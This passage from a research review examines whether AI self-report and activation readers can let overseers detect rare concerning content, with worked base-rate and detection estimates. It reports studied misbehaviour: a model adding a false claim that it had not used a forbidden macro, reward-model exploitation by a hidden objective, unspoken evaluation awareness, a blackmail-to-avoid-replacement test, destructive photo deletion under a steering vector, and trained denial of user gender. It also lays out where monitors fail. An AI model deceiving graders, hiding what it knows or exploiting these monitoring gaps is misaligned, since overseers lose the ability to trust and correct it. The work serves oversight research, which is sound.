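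But post-training also seems to build part of the reporting mechanism, since the gates respond to injections much less in Gemma's base version than in the assistant version. The evidence could exist before the mechanism that turns it into an answer, in which case post-training would partly reveal an ability and partly create one.

Naming has a similar explanation. Training on forty concepts can't teach a model the words for "volcano" or "octopus", so Fonseca Rivera's model must have used a connection between directions and words that it already had. Training may have taught it only when to use that connection and how to phrase the answer. The paper claims only that the model learned a transferable skill for decoding such vectors.

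For the smallest Llama model, it seems more likely that training created a new detector. Before training, the model couldn't reliably find the sentence at any combination of layer and strength, and its best result was 15.4%. Training on concept vectors raised its average accuracy to 60.6%, compared with only 14.9% for random vectors. Injecting at one fixed layer during training gave 28.2%. If the model could already detect the disturbance and had only learned to report it, its accuracy should have depended less on the type of vector and the choice of layer used in training.

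### Training at high strength

These studies provide little evidence about concepts that make up a small share of the activations. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, accuracy was highest at the lowest strength tested, so it might improve further at lower strengths before it falls. Both this paper and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* give strengths as absolute lengths, and *Training Introspective Behavior* doesn't report the activation lengths needed to convert them into shares. The averages in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* also combine results from all its strengths, from 1 to 10.

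Training on strong injections could even leave a model insensitive to weak ones. If every training example has either no injection or one with a strength of at least 40, a detector with a cutoff of 20 will make no mistakes in training but will miss a concept injected at 10. Varying the strength between 40 and 100, as Fonseca Rivera did, doesn't prevent this.

The trained vector for Gemma comes closest to a test of minority concepts. Its training included concept strengths from 2 to 5. At layer 37, where a strength of 4 is about 36% of the activation's length, a strength of 2 would give a perpendicular concept a share of about 3%. But the reported gains appear to come from the study's usual strength of 4, which would give a share of about 11%. Testing the trained vector on concepts at a strength of 2 or lower would show how much of the evidence for a weak concept Gemma normally leaves unreported.

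## Whether self-report can detect rare but concerning content

Anyone who monitors a deployed model through self-report has only its answers to work with, whether the model is unable to report something or withholds it. The content they most want to find is probably rare in at least one of three ways: few conversations contain it, it appears at only a few tokens of a long conversation, or it makes up a small share of each activation. A method that handles one kind of rarity can fail with another. For example, a probe that runs on every token can catch a signal that lasts for one word, but most of its alarms may still be false if only one conversation in 10,000 contains the signal.

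### When few conversations contain the content

Suppose 100 conversations in a million contain the concerning content, and an overseer asks the model about its internal state once in each conversation. If the model reports the content 20% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.1 did with injected concepts at its best setting, the overseer finds 20 of the 100 cases. If the model also reports the content in 0.1% of the conversations that don't contain it, the overseer gets about 1,000 false alarms, and only about 2% of alarms are real.

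Even so, the alarms are useful because an overseer would have to read only about 51 flagged conversations to find one case, compared with about 10,000 chosen at random. A positive report can therefore justify a closer look, but it isn't enough to show that anything is wrong.

The false-alarm rate is hard to measure precisely enough for this purpose. A model with a true rate of $p$ has a $(1-p)^{100}$ chance of raising no false alarms in 100 control trials. For a rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%. In the million conversations, a model with that rate would raise about 30,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.002%. Ruling out a higher rate with the usual 95% confidence would take about 150,000 control trials with no false alarms.

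Self-report works much better when there is already reason to suspect the content is present. If one conversation in ten contained it, 96% of the alarms would be real at the same detection rate of 20% and false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

An overseer could also ask the same question several times. If each try independently had a 20% chance of detecting the content, ten tries would catch $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, of cases. But false alarms would also accumulate unless the overseer required more than one positive answer.

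| When the overseer counts an alarm | Real cases found, out of 100 | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, answered yes | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Ten questions, at least one yes | 89 | 9,950 | 0.9% |
| Ten questions, at least two yeses | 62 | 45 | 58% |

The last row probably overstates how much repeated questions help, because the table assumes independent answers, while in practice the model answers every time from the same conversation. Gemma failed to detect 63 of 500 injected concepts in any of 100 trials each, and asking again would not help with concepts like these. If the model could never report half of the concerning cases and reported the other half 40% of the time, its average would still be 20%, but ten questions would find only about 50 cases. A prompt that announced "Trial 30" reliably led Gemma to report apples, so a conversation that causes one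 false alarm might also cause false alarms on all ten questions.

### Injected pain that models don't report

Most experiments on self-report inject harmless concepts such as bread or volcanoes. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, used a more worrying concept, pain, by way of a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in several open models. The direction separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and painless bodily sensations. When Tagliabue and colleagues added it to fine-tuned models, the models often chose destructive actions, such as deleting a user's photographs.

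Ferrara added this direction to Llama 3.1 8B and to Qwen2.5 7B and 32B while they read and completed an ordinary task. In a new turn, Ferrara asked the model whether anything had changed and had it choose from pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing. Some tests used Qwen models with adapters, small sets of extra weights that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the models from denying that they have feelings.

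An injection also changes what the model writes, so the model might identify the emotion by rereading its own answer. To control for this, Ferrara asked the question again with the same altered answer in view but no vector active. Ferrara tested the smaller models in 108 conditions covering pain, sadness and fear. In 106 of them, there was no trial where the model named the emotion correctly with the vector but not without it. The 32-billion-parameter model, with and without its adapter, never named injected pain in 2,880 trials.

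A small share can't explain these failures. The added vectors were between 0.3 and 1.5 times as long as a typical activation, so if they were perpendicular to it, the pain direction made up between 8% and 69% of the result.

The information was also present at the token just before the report. A probe there could distinguish pain from sadness with a balanced accuracy of 98% to 100%, compared with 58% to 77% when only the altered text was available. But a probe has the same base-rate problem as self-report. If it were right 99% of the time whether or not the content was present, it would find 99 of the 100 cases in a million conversations but also raise about 10,000 false alarms.

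The models learned to report only the states included in their training. After training on 80 tasks, models without the denial-removing adapters named injected pain, sadness and fear correctly on all 40 new tasks. In a separate experiment, Ferrara trained two models on six directions and tested them on five others. With the wording used in training, Llama never named the new directions correctly, and Qwen did so at most 6% of the time. Qwen described sadness as pain every time. An overseer therefore couldn't train a model to report a few worrying states and rely on it to report the rest.

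In these tests, the vector was no longer active while the model wrote its report. Ferrara also tried leaving it on. With the vector at 0.6 times the activation's length, close to the strength Tagliabue and colleagues used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of its reports. The table gives the results at 1.5 times the activation's length. The second column shows how the model judged a neutral passage while the vector was active. The third shows how the same model, without the vector, judged the answer it had written while the vector was active.

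| Model | Names pain in itself | Names pain in a neutral passage | Names pain in the altered answer, with no vector active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 37.8% | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 1.1% | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B with adapter | 2.2% | 0.0% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 32B | 2.2% | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 32B with adapter | 3.9% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

Llama's reports of pain are not good evidence that it detected pain, because it reported pain just as often for the neutral passage. At this strength, most of the models' reports no longer followed the required format, so a second model had to classify them. For the Qwen models, reading the ordinary answer was a better way to find the injected state than asking about it.

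The models did better with fear and sadness. In six of 20 comparisons, they named the injected emotion more often in themselves than in the neutral passage, by 2 to 30 percentage points. For example, when fear was injected at the higher strength, the smaller Qwen model named it in 37.2% of its reports about itself and 7.5% of its judgements of the passage.

The pain direction also had serious effects on behaviour. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen could either delete the user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain vector and never without it. In a related task, it made 373 harmful choices with the vector applied and did not name pain after any of them.

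"Pain" may be the wrong name for this direction. When Ferrara added it to Llama and had the model complete sentences about how it felt, it wrote words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never mentioned physical pain. A model that detected something closer to shame might reasonably not choose "pain". But a misleading label can't explain why the larger Qwen, without its adapter, answered in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed.

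Such uniform answers can hide internal evidence, as in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara therefore also measured how much probability the two smaller models gave to each of eleven possible answers. In Qwen, injecting joy, calm or the ocean tended to raise the probability of the matching answer more than that of the others, but injecting pain or sadness didn't. But none of the prompts explained how a model might detect an injection, and such an explanation greatly improved detection in *Latent Introspection*.

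### Factors that affect decisions without being mentioned

Models can also fail to mention ordinary factors that affect their decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to assess applications for jobs, loans and university places and to write out their reasoning. Another language model proposed factors that might matter, such as gender or formal writing, and for each one made two versions of each application meant to differ only in that factor.

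The researchers compared how often the decision changed in each direction. If one direction was more common than chance would explain, they concluded that the factor had influenced the model. They called the influence *unverbalized* if the model gave the factor as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than for others, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in one and acceptable in the other. The unverbalized effects in the study ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Those involving gender favoured women, and those involving race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants.

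Models differed greatly in how much they mentioned. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Grok sometimes mentioned such a factor only to call it irrelevant, so a mention doesn't show that the factor affected the decision.

This evidence covers only what models volunteer. Arcuschin and colleagues didn't ask the models whether religion had mattered, and a direct question might have produced an honest answer or a denial. They also didn't measure religion's share of the activations.

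Their method is a useful alternative to self-report because it doesn't depend on the model's honesty. When they gave Gemma secret instructions to favour or penalise certain applicants, the method found 85% of the planted biases. However, it can only test factors that someone has already thought of. It also needs hundreds or thousands of paired decisions, so it can show that a model is biased overall but not which decisions the bias changed.

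### Natural language autoencoders and small components

An activation reader can describe a model's internal state without relying on the model's self-report. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained readers for three Claude models. Each reader consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a short description of it, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone.

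The researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, because some early runs without this step had produced garbled descriptions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original activation, while the reconstructor learned to make better use of those descriptions. This process does not directly reward a description for being true.

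They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\operatorname{mean}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length one, $\hat{h}$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished readers scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

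This leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, easily enough to contain a minority concept. If a description omits a concept with a 1% share, the squared error for that activation rises by about 0.01. If the average activation accounts for half of the squared length, the omission lowers the score for that activation by two percentage points. If only one activation in 10,000 contains the concept, the overall score falls by 0.0002 percentage points. A reader could therefore miss every instance of a rare, weak concept with almost no effect on its score.

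The reward is calculated separately for each activation, so a description that mentions a weak concept can still earn slightly more than one that doesn't. But the verbalizer has fewer than 500 tokens for each description, and describing larger components will usually increase the reward more. The sparse autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained neglected smaller components in much the same way.

These readers find more than you would expect from their scores. The reader for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than the readers for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of the five tests of whether descriptions contained known information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a reader for a model whose hidden objective was to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. The reader's training texts never mentioned these biases, but its descriptions did, probably because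 the reader began as a copy of that model. In the small split-vector comparison on Llama-3.3-70B, a reader of this type named both concepts in every mixture.

Readers have also detected concerning content that the model didn't mention. During training, for example, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of code shortcut, even though its instructions prohibited them. It then added a line to its code claiming that it hadn't used one. The reader's descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead whoever graded the task.

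Such descriptions can't be taken literally, because they often include false details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them against the original text, claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. Training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. These checks covered only claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking this way.

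The most systematic test examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being evaluated. The reader found signs of this in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being evaluated. The signs became less common, or at least no more common, when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. The researchers didn't ask the model whether it thought it was being tested, so, as with biased decisions, the results don't show that self-report fails. They argue that a direct question might lead the model to work out the answer afresh, and that a deceptive model might lie.

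In another test, the researchers added a vector for being in an evaluation, a tenth as long as a typical activation. This increased the signs of awareness on all six evaluations, and subtracting the vector reduced them. At one layer, a vector of that length would have a share of about 1%. But they added it at every layer, so its share was probably much larger in the activations the reader received. Adding the vector also changed the model's responses, so the reader may have detected the altered text.

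### Signals that appear at only a few tokens

Even a strong concept can be hard to find if it appears at only a few tokens. Goldberg and colleagues found this pattern in text and images, and similar cases occur in Claude. In one test, a tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 a deliberately wrong result for a sum, and the model reported its own answer without mentioning the conflict. Deception appeared in the descriptions at the token where the model gave that answer, but not at the tokens before it. In the model with the hidden objective, references to the scoring system's biases were most common just before the reply.

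A method that reads only a sample of tokens can easily miss the few where a concept is readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation. If the concept is readable at 5% of tokens, this catches it 92% of the time. The rate falls to 39% at 1% of tokens and to 5% at 0.1%.

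This seems to have happened in a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The reader detected suspicion of a test less often than Claude openly stated it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 sampled tokens rarely included the few where Claude mentioned its suspicion. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark didn't mention the suspicion, so sampling wasn't the only problem.

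Reading every token could also produce many false alarms. The reader flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. If these were false alarms, and errors at different tokens were independent, the error rate would be about 0.08% per token. At that rate, a reader that checked every token would flag about 98% of ordinary 5,000-token responses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often true when they appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Trusting only those claims could reduce false alarms, but it would make the reader more likely to miss real content that appears at a single token.

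Self-report may have an advantage here, because a model can use every earlier token when it answers. In experiments, models identified the word where a concept had been injected, so they can use earlier tokens this way, at least when the injection is very strong.

Self-report also takes far less compute than a natural language autoencoder, which writes about 500 tokens for each activation. At 50 activations per conversation, a million conversations would require 25 billion tokens of description. An overseer could instead use the autoencoder only on the roughly 1,020 conversations that self-report flagged, which would take about a thousandth as many tokens. If the autoencoder wrongly flagged 4% of harmless conversations, and its errors were independent of the model's, only about 40 of the 1,000 false alarms would remain. This approach would still miss the 80 cases that the model never reported.

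### Readers that answer questions

Some activation readers answer specific questions instead of writing a general description. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained one for Llama 3.1 8B. An encoder scores each activation against 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the 16 highest-scoring ones. A language model, the decoder, receives only these 16 and answers questions about them. The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together to predict the next part of a text, then trained the decoder further on questions about what Llama assumed about its user.

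One experiment injected concepts from Lindsey's study into Llama and compared the model's own reports with those of a decoder that reads its activations. The decoder was given the activations for the message "Hi." and asked whether the model was thinking about any specific concepts. Llama was asked what it was thinking about, with the injection active throughout its answer. The decoder named the injected concept, or something directly relevant to it, much more often than Llama did, even though the decoder had not been trained on injections.

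This is good evidence that a reader can find a concept the model doesn't report. But the experiment used only one injection strength, so it doesn't show whether the decoder would do as well with weaker concepts. The encoder's limit of 16 concepts could be a particular problem, because a concept that ranks seventeenth at every token never reaches the decoder. In one test with disguised harmful requests, removing the limit more than tripled the rate at which the decoder recognised what the model was about to do.

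Huang and colleagues also asked Llama a difficult question about prime numbers, with the answer included in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation, while the decoder revealed the hint much more often. Because the hint was in the prompt, the decoder may only have recovered the prompt's text from the activations. Llama may also have been able to report the hint but withheld it because the prompt called it secret.

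*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general tool for reading activations. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of a model that takes activations as input alongside an ordinary question. The researchers trained it to answer questions about system prompts, classify texts, and predict the words before or after an activation. They then tested it on models trained to conceal something. When a model had to give hints about a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, versus 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's activations.

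Oracles are not trained to express uncertainty, so they often give an answer when they have little evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) tried to reduce two resulting problems: hallucination, where the oracle invents specific details, and vagueness, where its answer is too general to be proven wrong. Better training data helped with both, but the improved oracles still hallucinated often.

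Oracles can also be too cautious, much like models reporting on themselves. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle almost always answered "no", so its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. But the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" were much more informative. In 83% of comparisons between a case with flattery and a case without it, the oracle gave "yes" a higher score relative to "no" for the case with flattery.

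Questioning an oracle repeatedly can make it more reliable, but leaves many cases unanswered. On a version of the secret-word task, a single answer was correct 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then took ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, with 94.3% of the answers correct. The oracle thus answered about 18% of all cases correctly, which means the rule discarded more than half of the correct answers along with most of the wrong ones.

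A model trained to read activations can also learn to miss a concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models that were hiding a secret word. In one comparison, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time, but oracles trained on a model hiding the word named it only 35% of the time. Probes could still find the word inside these oracles, so an oracle's failure to name a concept doesn't prove that the concept is absent either.

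### When silence would count as evidence

If a model reports only 20% of cases, its silence is weak evidence that the content is absent. In the example with 100 cases in a million conversations, the chance that a particular conversation contains the content falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 12,500 when the model reports nothing. If the chance was initially 10%, it falls only to about 8%.

A model's failure to report concerning content makes that content about ten times less likely only if the model reports at least 90% of cases. Suppose that its false-alarm rate is 0.1% and that its sensitivity (d′) is proportional to the concept's strength. Detection would then rise from 20% to 90% only if the concept were about 1.9 times as strong. A small component's share of the activation grows roughly with the square of its strength, so a concept that the model reports 20% of the time at a 1% share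 would need a share of nearly 4% to be reported 90% of the time.

Before taking the lack of a report as evidence that a concept is absent, researchers would need to measure how often the model reports the concept at the share that matters. If that share is 1%, they would have to test at 1% instead of extrapolating from stronger injections. They would need 29 correct reports in a row to show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 90%, or 299 to show that it is at least 99%. These trials should use different conversations, because repeating one prompt shows only how the model responds to that prompt.

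Each worrying concept would need its own calibration, since models differ so much in which concepts they report. The tests should include the stronger content that normally accompanies the concept, and in some tests the concept should be strong at only a few tokens. The tests should also include naturally occurring examples, with a probe or another independent method to measure the concept's share of the activations. Otherwise, a good result might apply only to injected concepts that stand out from the conversation.

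Even careful calibration could fail if the model had learned to conceal the content. Karvonen and colleagues tested some models that had learned a user's gender during training and used it in their answers, but had also learned to deny knowing it. If such a model failed to report the gender, that would not be evidence that the information was absent, even if a model that had not learned the denial reported it reliably.
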